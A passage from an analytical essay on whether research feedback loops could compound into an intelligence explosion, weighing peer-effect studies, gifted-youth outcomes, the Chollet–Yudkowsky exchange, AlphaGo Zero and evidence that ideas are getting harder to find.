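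These are opinions, and Feynman's own story only partly supports his. His worst dry spell came while he was teaching at Cornell University, and he later realised that preparing lectures had taken up most of his time. He recovered after deciding that he had no duty to meet anyone's expectations and could play with physics for fun. Within a week he was working out the motion of a plate he had seen wobbling in the cafeteria, which led him back to the work that won him a Nobel Prize. That freedom is close to what Flexner wanted to provide.

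Hamming's before-and-after comparison also has a statistical problem. People appointed just after their greatest success will usually do less well later, even if the institute has no effect on them, because few people have two such successes. A fair test would compare the Institute's professors with equally distinguished scientists of the same age who stayed elsewhere. No published study of this kind seems to exist.

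### Von Neumann's computer

The Institute's clearest attempt to use thought to produce more thought was building a general-purpose electronic computer for scientific research. Von Neumann persuaded the Institute to let him build it in late 1945, though some of the faculty objected. The Institute had no laboratories, so the engineers started in a basement. The *Finding Aid for Director's Office*, a guide to the Institute's archives, shows that the Army, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied most of the money.

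The project took nearly six years, almost twice as long as planned, mainly because the memory was hard to build. In the summer of 1951, scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory ran a thermonuclear calculation on the machine around the clock for about 60 days and found only about half a dozen errors. Meteorologists at the Institute used the machine for the first computer models of weather and climate. People had built a tool that did part of their thinking, which let them attempt problems they could not have attempted before.

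Von Neumann wanted the design to be public, and his team sent detailed progress reports to other laboratories. The Institute's history of the *Electronic Computer Project* names a dozen copies, including machines in Illinois, Los Alamos, Stockholm, Moscow, Sydney and Rehovot. The Los Alamos copy and one at Argonne National Laboratory were running before the original was finished, because their builders could learn from the prototype's troubles. The open reports shortened the time between generations of machines, because other groups could start building the next one before the last was finished.

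The Institute did not build a second computer. Von Neumann left for a post at the Atomic Energy Commission and died in 1957, so the project lost the professor who had argued for it. The Institute remained committed to theory, and Princeton University became the machine's main user. In 1960 the Institute gave the machine to the Smithsonian. The most likely explanation is that the feedback helped people the Institute did not especially want to employ, such as engineers, meteorologists and weapons physicists. A better computer did little for most of its pure mathematicians, so they had little reason to pay for another. As with the transistor, most later improvement happened elsewhere, although von Neumann had intended the work to spread.

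### German science after the dismissals of 1933

We cannot tell from the prizes or the computer whether the members made one another better, because able people seek out able colleagues, and a department's brilliance may come entirely from its recruitment. Economists address this problem with natural experiments, in which an outside event adds or removes colleagues for reasons unrelated to the work of the people around them.

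In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including university staff. Within two years, universities lost 13.6 per cent of their physicists, 13.1 per cent of their chemists and 18.3 per cent of their mathematicians, Einstein and von Neumann among them. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) followed the scientists who stayed, using data from all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938.

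Losing departmental colleagues, even those with the same specialism, such as other theoretical physicists, made no detectable difference to the remaining scientists' publications. The published version of *Peer effects in science* (2011) adds that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the productivity of those around them. Scientists of the time constantly wrote to colleagues at other universities, so they could get good criticism from outside their own department. However, the data end in 1938 and would miss benefits that take longer to appear.

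Losing a coauthor, by contrast, did make scientists less productive. In the 2009 draft, productivity fell by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry when the coauthor was of average quality, and by more when the coauthor was better. The fall was confined to people who had published together in the previous four years, which suggests that active work together mattered more than acquaintance. Part of the fall comes from the papers that the pair would have written, though Waldinger found signs of a further effect.

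Doctoral students depended on their departments much more than professors did. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsion of mathematics professors to estimate how faculty quality affects doctoral students. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger suggests that young researchers need a good department because they do not yet have a network outside it.

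These results fit poorly with Flexner's design. He put able people near one another, but having able colleagues nearby had no measurable effect on German professors. He also did without doctoral students, who gained most from good professors. The Institute could still have benefited through its visitors, since some Members were young enough to be learning their trade and some found coauthors there.

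### Deaths of star scientists

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used sudden deaths instead of dismissals. They identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while active in research, at an average age of 57. They compared the stars' coauthors, an average of 47 per star, with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had not died.

After a star scientist died, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent. The decline took three or four years to become clear and never reversed, so grief is an unlikely cause. It also appeared in papers that the star would not have co-written. Output fell by 12.2 per cent among coauthors working on the topics closest to the star's. Losses were larger when the star had been highly cited, but not when the star had been especially well funded. Azoulay and colleagues conclude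 that the coauthors lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

Coauthors at the same institution as the star fared no worse than those elsewhere, which agrees with the German evidence. This comparison is harder to interpret than the German one, because a university may compensate a department for losing its star. Coauthors who appeared only in the middle of the author list, usually a sign of a minor role, suffered no net loss.

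A loss of 5 to 8 per cent across 47 coauthors adds up to the entire output of roughly two to four average coauthors, on top of the star's own. That is a large return to one person's ability, but it must be weighed against the effect on the rest of the field. In later work with Christian Fons-Rosen, described in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), Azoulay and Graff Zivin found that scientists who had never collaborated with the star published 8 per cent more in the star's field after the death. The extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from newcomers. A star apparently helps collaborators but discourages outsiders from entering the field, so the net effect on science is smaller than the coauthors' losses imply and could even be negative.

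### Émigré chemists and Soviet mathematicians

Some of the scientists Germany expelled went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) used American patents to study how 26 émigré chemists affected invention there. They compared 60 technology classes in which émigrés patented with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigré classes relative to the others.

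Émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To rule this out, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have been planning an American career. This raised the estimate to 71 per cent. They think the simpler method understates the effect because antisemitic employers kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The estimates shrink when the comparison accounts for each class's earlier trend, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

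The growth came from Americans new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' coinventors kept patenting in the same fields through the 1950s, and so did the coinventors' own coinventors, who had less direct contact with the émigrés. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing an effect that passes from person to person.

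The result was very different in mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its mathematicians emigrated. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The émigrés' work filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total mathematical output grew greatly.

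A plausible reason for the difference is that the number of mathematics posts and journal pages was fixed in the short run, so an extra mathematician displaced another even if the two learned from each other. Chemistry had room for new inventors, since a patent does not use up a place that someone else needed. If this is right, the Soviet episode shows the effect of a shortage of places and is weak evidence about whether mathematicians learn from one another.

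In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran also studied the mathematicians who stayed behind. They found strong competition between people working on the same ideas, but benefits for those who had collaborated directly with high-quality researchers.

### How large a peer effect would have to be to compound

The gains from gathering able people compound only if each person's improvement causes enough improvement in others. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in one scientist's output raises the output of each of n coauthors by e per cent, and their gains spread to their own coauthors in the same way. Each step's total gain is then n × e times the previous step's, so the chain dies out unless n × e reaches 1. Here n × e corresponds to k in Fermi's pile.

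Waldinger's estimate for physics, that losing a coauthor lowers a scientist's output by 13 per cent, gives a rough value of 0.13 for e if smaller changes have proportionate effects. With three coauthors, n × e is 0.39, and a 10 per cent improvement in one scientist eventually raises the whole network's output by about 16 per cent of one scientist's output. For n × e to reach 1, each scientist would need nearly eight active coauthors, or between 12 and 20 if the effect is the 5 to 8 per cent that Azoulay and colleagues found.

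Many modern scientists have that many coauthors, yet their output does not grow without limit. The calculation overestimates the effect for several reasons. It counts lost joint papers as lost inspiration. It also assumes that ordinary coauthors have the influence of a star, which Azoulay and colleagues doubt. Most importantly, a scientist has limited time, so having more coauthors leaves less time for each, and e falls as n rises. Proximity alone has a measured e near zero, so it could not start a chain however many people shared the building.

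Recruitment can also make an institution's strengths compound. Moser and colleagues cite further work by Waldinger in which the German departments that lost scientists declined for a long time because they then hired weaker people. A strong department can presumably use its reputation to hire better people and become stronger. Much of that gain is a transfer, though, since a mathematician who moves to Princeton leaves a vacancy somewhere else.

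Training can create new ability, but an advantage passed from teacher to student grows only if the students end up further ahead than their teachers were. If each generation inherits half of its teachers' advantage, the first students have half, their students a quarter, and the next generation an eighth. The ratio of students' advantage to their teachers' can't be calculated from Waldinger's estimates, because he measures faculty quality on one scale and students' careers on another. Even a ratio slightly above 1 would compound slowly, since doctoral students usually need a decade or more to start training their own.

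## Exceptionally able individuals: how far results rise with ability

The founders of the Institute for Advanced Study assumed that exceptional minds produce exceptional results. François Chollet, who wrote the machine-learning library Keras, disputed this in a 2017 essay as part of his case against the intelligence explosion. He argued that if problem-solving depended mainly on the brain, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and "would take over the world". In his view, they do neither. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably become no more capable than a clever person living today.

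Chollet argues that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. He thinks most human intelligence now lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so these limit what a better brain can do.

The argument depends on a factual claim about able people and an inference from people to machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the factual claim with three names, von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, which Yudkowsky repeats in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, agreed with Chollet that people who changed history usually had more than intelligence to help them, and pointed to William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. Both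 sides could list more names, but a fairer test would select people for their ability before anyone knew what they would achieve, then track their achievements.

### Children who took a college entrance test at twelve

The psychologist Julian Stanley began such a test at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which he planned to run for 50 years. Its talent search invited children who scored in the top few per cent on their school's standardised tests to take the SAT, an American college entrance test, before they were 13 (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). School tests are too easy to separate the most able children, who get nearly everything right, but the SAT spreads out their scores. By 2006, the study had more than 5,000 participants in five cohorts (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*).

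The first two cohorts were in the top 1 per cent in ability for their age. Lubinski (2006) compares the share who earned doctorates with the share in two older studies of children in the same ability range.

| Study | Launched | Males with doctorates | Females with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman's study | 1920 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

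Barely 2 per cent of the general population has a PhD, according to the Fordham Institute. SMPY's researchers also count medical and law degrees as doctorates, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, but early test scores clearly predict a good deal. The table also supports Chollet's point about surroundings. The women in all three studies were about equally able by this standard, yet their rate of doctorates rose fivefold once universities and employers treated them differently.

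Differences within the top 1 per cent mattered too. Camilla Benbow, who later co-directed the study, compared the top and bottom quarters of this group over ten years on 37 educational measures, from test results to awards. The top quarter had a significant advantage on more than 90 per cent of them, according to Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005). Their paper, *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls to about age 33 and found that the top quarter's advantage continued into working life, in doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading universities. Park (2008) searched databases for the patents and scientific publications of 1,586 participants. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores at age 12 were more likely to have at least one patent or publication.

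Four decades later, the first two cohorts had produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents, according to the abstract quoted in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science by a statistician who was one of the children. Across all 1,975 original members, that is nearly four articles each and about one patent for every three people. Individual output varied greatly, since a few prolific academics can account for hundreds of articles.

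Another group allows a rough comparison with even rarer ability. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) followed 259 people whom Duke University had identified in childhood as having IQs of about 160 or more, roughly the top one in 10,000. By age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates and 9 per cent held patents. The doctorate rate is only about 1.4 times that of SMPY's first two cohorts, although the Duke group's level of ability is about a hundred times rarer. In the Duke group, 4.3 per cent had tenure at research universities, against 4.1 per cent of the SMPY members, who had had another decade to earn it.

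However, doctorates and tenure are poor measures of very high ability, because nobody needs a second doctorate and the number of professorships doesn't grow when the candidates are cleverer. Articles and patents have no such limit, but counting them gives a minor result the same weight as a revolutionary one. The study still refutes the claim that high ability makes little difference to what people achieve. It doesn't support the idea that a very high IQ lets someone take over the world, though few of the participants seem to have sought that kind of power.

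### High earners and the search for a threshold

Income is a closer measure than a doctorate of the power over one's circumstances that Chollet wrote about. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men, taken at 18 or 19 for military service, with what they earned between 35 and 45. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, roughly the 84th percentile. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in income. Fortune (2023) reports that the researchers thought family resources or luck were more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

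The result may be peculiar to Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the analysis on 336,000 Finnish men at the same ages. The two countries' curves look alike for the bottom nine-tenths of earners, but the Finnish one then gets steeper. Finns in the top 1 per cent of earners scored on average at the 80th percentile, 12 points above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö considered differences in how each country separates wages from capital income, and in how seriously recruits took the test, as possible explanations, but called the disagreement a mystery. A later study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found the same steepening in Norway.

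Even in Finland, high pay does not require exceptional ability. Only 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of earners had the highest of the nine possible test scores.

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, found no score beyond which more ability stopped being useful. This counts against the popular idea that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120, roughly the top tenth of the population. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to test whether a curve predicted people's later education, work, health and social lives better than a straight line. It hardly ever did, and allowing for a curve explained on average another 0.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

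They found little or no acceleration either, so their result is evidence against steeply rising returns as well as against a plateau. It concerns ordinary high ability, though, because a representative sample of that size would include only about 65 people with an IQ above 145 and about five in the top one in 10,000.

### Why the findings need not conflict

Brown and colleagues looked at how people of different abilities fared later, whereas Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able people at different earnings levels were. These approaches can give very different results because brilliant people are rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 brilliant people, 10% of whom become top earners, and 100,000 merely able people, 1% of whom do. Brilliant people are then ten times as likely to become top earners, but they make up only one in eleven top earners.

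Average ability can fall at the very top only if luck can take people further than skill can. Rarity alone would not cause the fall. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. The most successful agents were less skilled on average than the moderately successful ones, because a run of early luck had carried ordinary agents to the top. Careers may well work like this, since a good first job leads to a better second one. The process is self-amplifying, but it improves people's positions without changing their ability.

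The tests also differ in the highest level of ability they can measure. The Swedish army used a scale of one to nine, and about 15 per cent of the sample scored eight or nine, according to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). Someone in the top few per cent and someone in the top one in 10,000 would both get a nine. This ceiling probably didn't cause the Swedish plateau, because the top earners averaged only about seven and Terviö found almost the same Finnish curve with the nine-point scale as with a much finer one. But because of the ceiling, we can learn almost nothing from the army data about the kind of people Chollet had in mind.

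SMPY selected children who were good at mathematics and mostly counted achievements that reward it. Someone who sells a business at 40 may have relied much more on persuasion or appetite for risk, which the Swedish test didn't measure. Both studies are also observational. Able children often have educated parents, and their teachers may give them more attention, so the difference in their later careers can't all be attributed to ability.

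Finally, the shape of the curve depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. Test designers rank people against others of their age, then assign scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means roughly the top 2 per cent, not 30 per cent more intelligence than an IQ of 100. If a person's expected number of patents doubled with every 15 IQ points, a graph of patents against IQ would rise ever more steeply. The graph would be a straight line if IQ were replaced with a score that itself doubled every 15 points, and it would show diminishing returns if that score quadrupled instead. All three scores put people in the same order, and nothing in the test makes one of them the true measure.

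"Superlinear in IQ" therefore has no fixed meaning. Neither does Chollet's claim that the very able lack "proportionally exceptional" power, since nobody can say what the right proportion would be. The shape of the curve also depends on how results are measured, as Terviö's Finnish data show. As test scores rise, men's rank in the earnings distribution rises almost linearly from the 15th to the 90th percentile and steepens only slightly after that. The steepening was clearer when he measured earnings in euros.

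None of these studies shows how many average researchers it takes to match one exceptional researcher, which is the figure that models of AI research would need. An IQ score would be even less useful for AI systems. People who do well on IQ tests tend to do well at many other things, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that this holds for machines, which may excel at the test and fail at tasks that look obvious.

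### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky mainly disputes the inference from clever people to machines, rather than the facts about clever people. Einstein did not have a brain 100 times larger than other people's, or one that ran 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein also couldn't have had much mental machinery that others lack. Suppose a new ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour each gene for its part in the whole. Complex abilities can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of the parts. On this account, human minds all share one design with small variations, and comparing them can't show what a different design could do. Yudkowsky adds that the reasoning he disputes, applied to the cleverest chimpanzee, would have ruled out human technology.

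Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had started from a large collection of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and after three days played far better than any person. Yudkowsky points out that nobody, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten its masters. If the best human performance is not an upper limit in Go, anyone who thinks it is one in science or AI design needs to explain why those fields are different.

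This answer to Chollet's inference succeeds, because data from a narrow range of similar minds can't establish a ceiling far outside that range, and Brown and colleagues found no sign of one within it. But by the same reasoning, human genius isn't evidence for an intelligence explosion either, since von Neumann's brain was too much like everyone else's to show how much a radically better design would gain.

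The evidence fits Chollet's claim about surroundings better than his claim about brains, and Yudkowsky accepts part of the claim about surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have to wait for their computers, and guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold. Both expect a bottleneck, but they disagree about how much of the gain would remain, and we can't tell who is right from the careers of mathematically gifted children.

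### What three days of Go can show

DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program could learn that fast because the rules of Go are complete, a computer can simulate them exactly, and they determine who won at the end of every game. It could therefore get accurate results without waiting for experiments.

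The training was also a feedback loop, since each stronger version produced better games for the next one to learn from. But the loop improved only the program's play. It did not change the learning method, which DeepMind's engineers had designed. Yudkowsky says he would not remotely consider the program the kind of self-improving AI he had in mind. He uses it to show how quickly a machine can pass the human level.

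Few research problems give feedback as quick and clear as Go's. Testing a drug's long-term safety takes years, and confirming a new theory may too. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should expect a sharp line between Go and the rest of thinking, when human civilisation also taught itself without outside help. There may be no sharp line, but civilisation took thousands of years to teach itself, partly because its experiments were slow and their results hard to read. Some research is closer to Go. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, and it can quickly time a new piece of code. AlphaGo Zero is a good guide to problems like these, where a machine can make millions of attempts and mark them itself, but a much weaker guide to problems where each attempt takes a year.

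## A century of organised research: more scientists and harder problems

Science already improves its own tools. Physicists' discoveries led to computers, which physicists now use to make further discoveries. If this kind of feedback loop were enough for an explosion, scientific progress should have been accelerating for a long time. Chollet thinks it hasn't, and he regards science as a good model of what a self-improving AI would do.

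### Exponential resources and linear progress

Chollet made this argument in a blog essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), and later in an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he thinks physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He dismisses the exponential growth in papers and patents as evidence of faster progress because it mainly reflects how many people work in research.

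In his view, bottlenecks absorb the gains, because when one part of a system improves, another begins to hold it back. As the number of researchers grows, each has to spend more time keeping up with the others. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and new experiments need more expensive equipment. Society must keep adding scientists and computers just to make the same progress each decade.

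Chollet's main evidence is work by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen in which, by his account, experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or so. The ratings showed no upward trend, and Chollet takes this to mean that progress is linear. But significance has no natural unit. If experts rated each discovery by how much it changed the field at the time, they were rating proportional changes, and a steady series of equal proportional changes is exponential growth.

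The 2012 essay also includes a small simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves a total impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline and concludes that an exponentially growing number of scientists can produce only linear progress.

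His numbers don't fit that conclusion. If each researcher achieved the same fraction of the previous one's score, the third would score about 120. The results are much closer to 801, 332 and 255, the scores we would expect if total impact grew with the square root of the number of researchers. Total impact would then grow by about 2 per cent a year if the number of researchers grew by 4 per cent a year, which is slower but still exponential until the field begins to run out of discoveries.

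Chollet then models an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery speeds up the next but is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so its speed does too, and progress fades to nothing as the discoveries keep shrinking. This result follows from the assumed rate of shrinkage, for which the simulation provides no evidence. Chollet concedes that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained.

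Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a more careful version of the argument. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. One of his examples is new drug approvals in the United States, which fell from over 40 per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that AI researchers will face the same trend, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. Even a small loss of research productivity in each round of self-improvement would become very large over many rounds. He thinks an intelligence explosion is still possible, but that its advocates need much stronger evidence than they have offered.

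### Eighteen times the research for the same rate of progress

Thorstad relies partly on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a study co-written by Charles Jones, whose equation appeared earlier. It divides the rate of improvement in a technology by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This measure also counts spending on equipment and materials, and it gives less weight to less able researchers, who are usually paid less.

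"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as a proportional improvement, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. The paper acknowledges that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Chollet could accept much of its evidence, since exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. They treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) again put the increase in research effort at more than 18-fold in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

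The table gives their results for other fields. The crop figures count only research on better seed. For new drugs, they measured research effort by drug companies' research spending, adjusted for wages. For breast cancer and heart disease, they used the number of published clinical trials. The last column is 1/β, which equals r if, as they assume, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas.

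| | Growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.1 |
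| New drugs approved, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | | |
| Breast cancer deaths, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | −10.1% | | |
| Heart disease deaths, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% | | |
| Sales of listed companies, over three decades | 4-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The medical rows have no β because Bloom and colleagues measured medical output as a number of drugs or years of life, and β needs a growth rate. American life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so medicine fits Chollet's picture of linear progress well. Each published clinical trial on breast cancer corresponded to about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but less than one by 2006.

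Research productivity doesn't always fall. In cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. In drug development it fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Bloom and colleagues found that it rose by 1.3 per cent a year for cotton when they also counted research on protecting crops from pests and weeds.

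The company figures are the weakest evidence, because a firm's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research and sales growth usually slows as a young company matures. Research productivity has also fallen across the whole economy. Since the 1930s, research effort has grown 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, has slowed. Moving to new technologies, from steam to electricity to semiconductors, has therefore not made up for research getting harder within each one.

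### Longer training, larger teams and disputed citations

One explanation for these declines is that the easiest ideas have already been found. The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation must learn more before it can add anything. People can respond by training for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need to work in teams. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing, as Bloom and colleagues note.

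Time lost to training can explain only a small part of the decline. A researcher who spends five more of 40 working years in training loses an eighth of a career, whereas productivity in chip research fell 18-fold. Narrow specialisation may reduce productivity much more, because nobody on a large team understands the whole problem and members have to explain their parts to one another.

In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied the effect of team size using over 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a study disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the work it built on, since it had apparently replaced that work. If later papers cited both, they counted the study as developing existing ideas. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. The pattern mostly held for the same people as they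 moved between small and large teams, so it doesn't simply reflect who chooses to work in each. But some problems need a large team, and developing existing ideas is also progress, so the growth in teams may have changed the kind of research people do without making it less valuable.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied a similar measure to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported that the average paper had become far less disruptive since 1945 in every broad field. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the decline came from faulty records. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score, because later papers that cite it cannot be counted as also citing the work it built on, and such papers are more common in older records. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline largely disappeared. Others pointed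 out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers scores even if the research is just as original. Park and colleagues responded that the decline remains after suitable corrections. Because the measure is disputed, the spending and output figures are better evidence that research has become harder.

### Whether ideas or growth are getting harder to find

Some economists accept that growth now takes more research but deny that ideas are harder to find. The study in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) tracks patenting by all American firms over 45 years. It finds that patents per unit of research input have risen, and that the relationship between a firm's patenting and its growth in labour productivity has been fairly steady. However, patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since Bell Labs patented both transistors and cable clamps, and firms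 may have become more eager to file them.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) compares research spending with productivity, rather than with patents, in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. According to its abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, the returns to research rose sharply, while competition made new technology obsolete faster. If one company's improvement makes a rival's improvement worthless, both can earn good returns on their research while the economy gains little.

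Both sides could be right, because Bloom and colleagues measure how much research sustains a given rate of growth, while their critics measure how much a firm gets from its own research. The explanation matters for Thorstad's argument because, to the extent that obsolescence explains the slowdown, the difficulty comes from competition among researchers as well as from the problem itself, and organising research differently might reduce it. The burden of knowledge is also partly a human limitation. Thorstad concedes that AI systems would be good at holding large amounts of knowledge, and Yudkowsky adds that every newborn human has to learn from scratch, whereas a program can be copied with its knowledge intact. Nobody has measured how much of the decline would remain if researchers never had to be trained.

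### Falling productivity can accompany acceleration

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, halving about every 10 years rather than every 13. But Bloom and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns were much milder in chips, because chips improved much faster. Their measure, β, is how steeply research productivity falls as technology improves. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by about 13 per cent. At the economy's β of 3.4, a doubling of total factor productivity would lower it by about 90 per cent.

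An 18-fold increase in research effort over 43 years is about 6.7 per cent a year, so r for chips is 35 divided by 6.7, or about 5. For the whole economy, β implies an r of about 0.3. If the number of researchers grew in proportion to the technology they were improving, progress would accelerate with the r measured for chips and slow down with the r measured for the economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts r for AI software in the range where progress would accelerate.

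Thorstad is right that small losses of productivity add up, but the number of researchers may grow faster. Suppose chips do the research, and the amount they can do is proportional to their number of transistors. After ten doublings at a β of 0.2, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, while the amount of research has risen 1,024-fold, so chip density grows 256 times as fast as it did at first. At a β of 3.4, productivity falls about 17-billion-fold, which far outweighs the increase in research. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if they are large enough, and they were small in Thorstad's example, Moore's law.

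However, an r of 5 describes an industry that could expand its equipment along with its staff, whereas an AI system that improved chips might add only thinking. If people and equipment contributed equally to research, so that effort grew with the square root of each, doubling the researchers alone would raise effort by 41 per cent, and r would drop from 5 to 2.5. In this kind of model, r would fall below 1 only if labour's share were less than a fifth. But the model assumes that extra thought can always make up for missing equipment. If designers are already waiting for test chips, more designers may add nothing. Research spending also leaves out most of the cost of building chip factories, which Thorstad notes now cost billions of dollars each.

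The figures also miss research in universities and other branches of materials science that benefited chip makers. If that research grew faster than the industry's own, the true r is lower. If Bloom and colleagues missed some of the companies active in the 1970s, research grew more slowly than they estimated and the true r is higher. They counted spending in several ways, and the increase ranged from 8-fold, which gives an r of about 7, to 26-fold, which gives about 4.6. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold increase and an r of about 2.6, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

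A larger uncertainty is whether twice as many transistors can do twice as much research. If research capacity grew only with the square root of chip density, r measured in units of research would be 2.5. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration that found that exponentially more computing brought only linear gains in performance. Part of this result comes from the scales used to measure performance, as with Elo ratings, and none of them measures how much chip research a computer can do. The survey is still a good reason not to assume that research capacity grows in proportion to the number of transistors.

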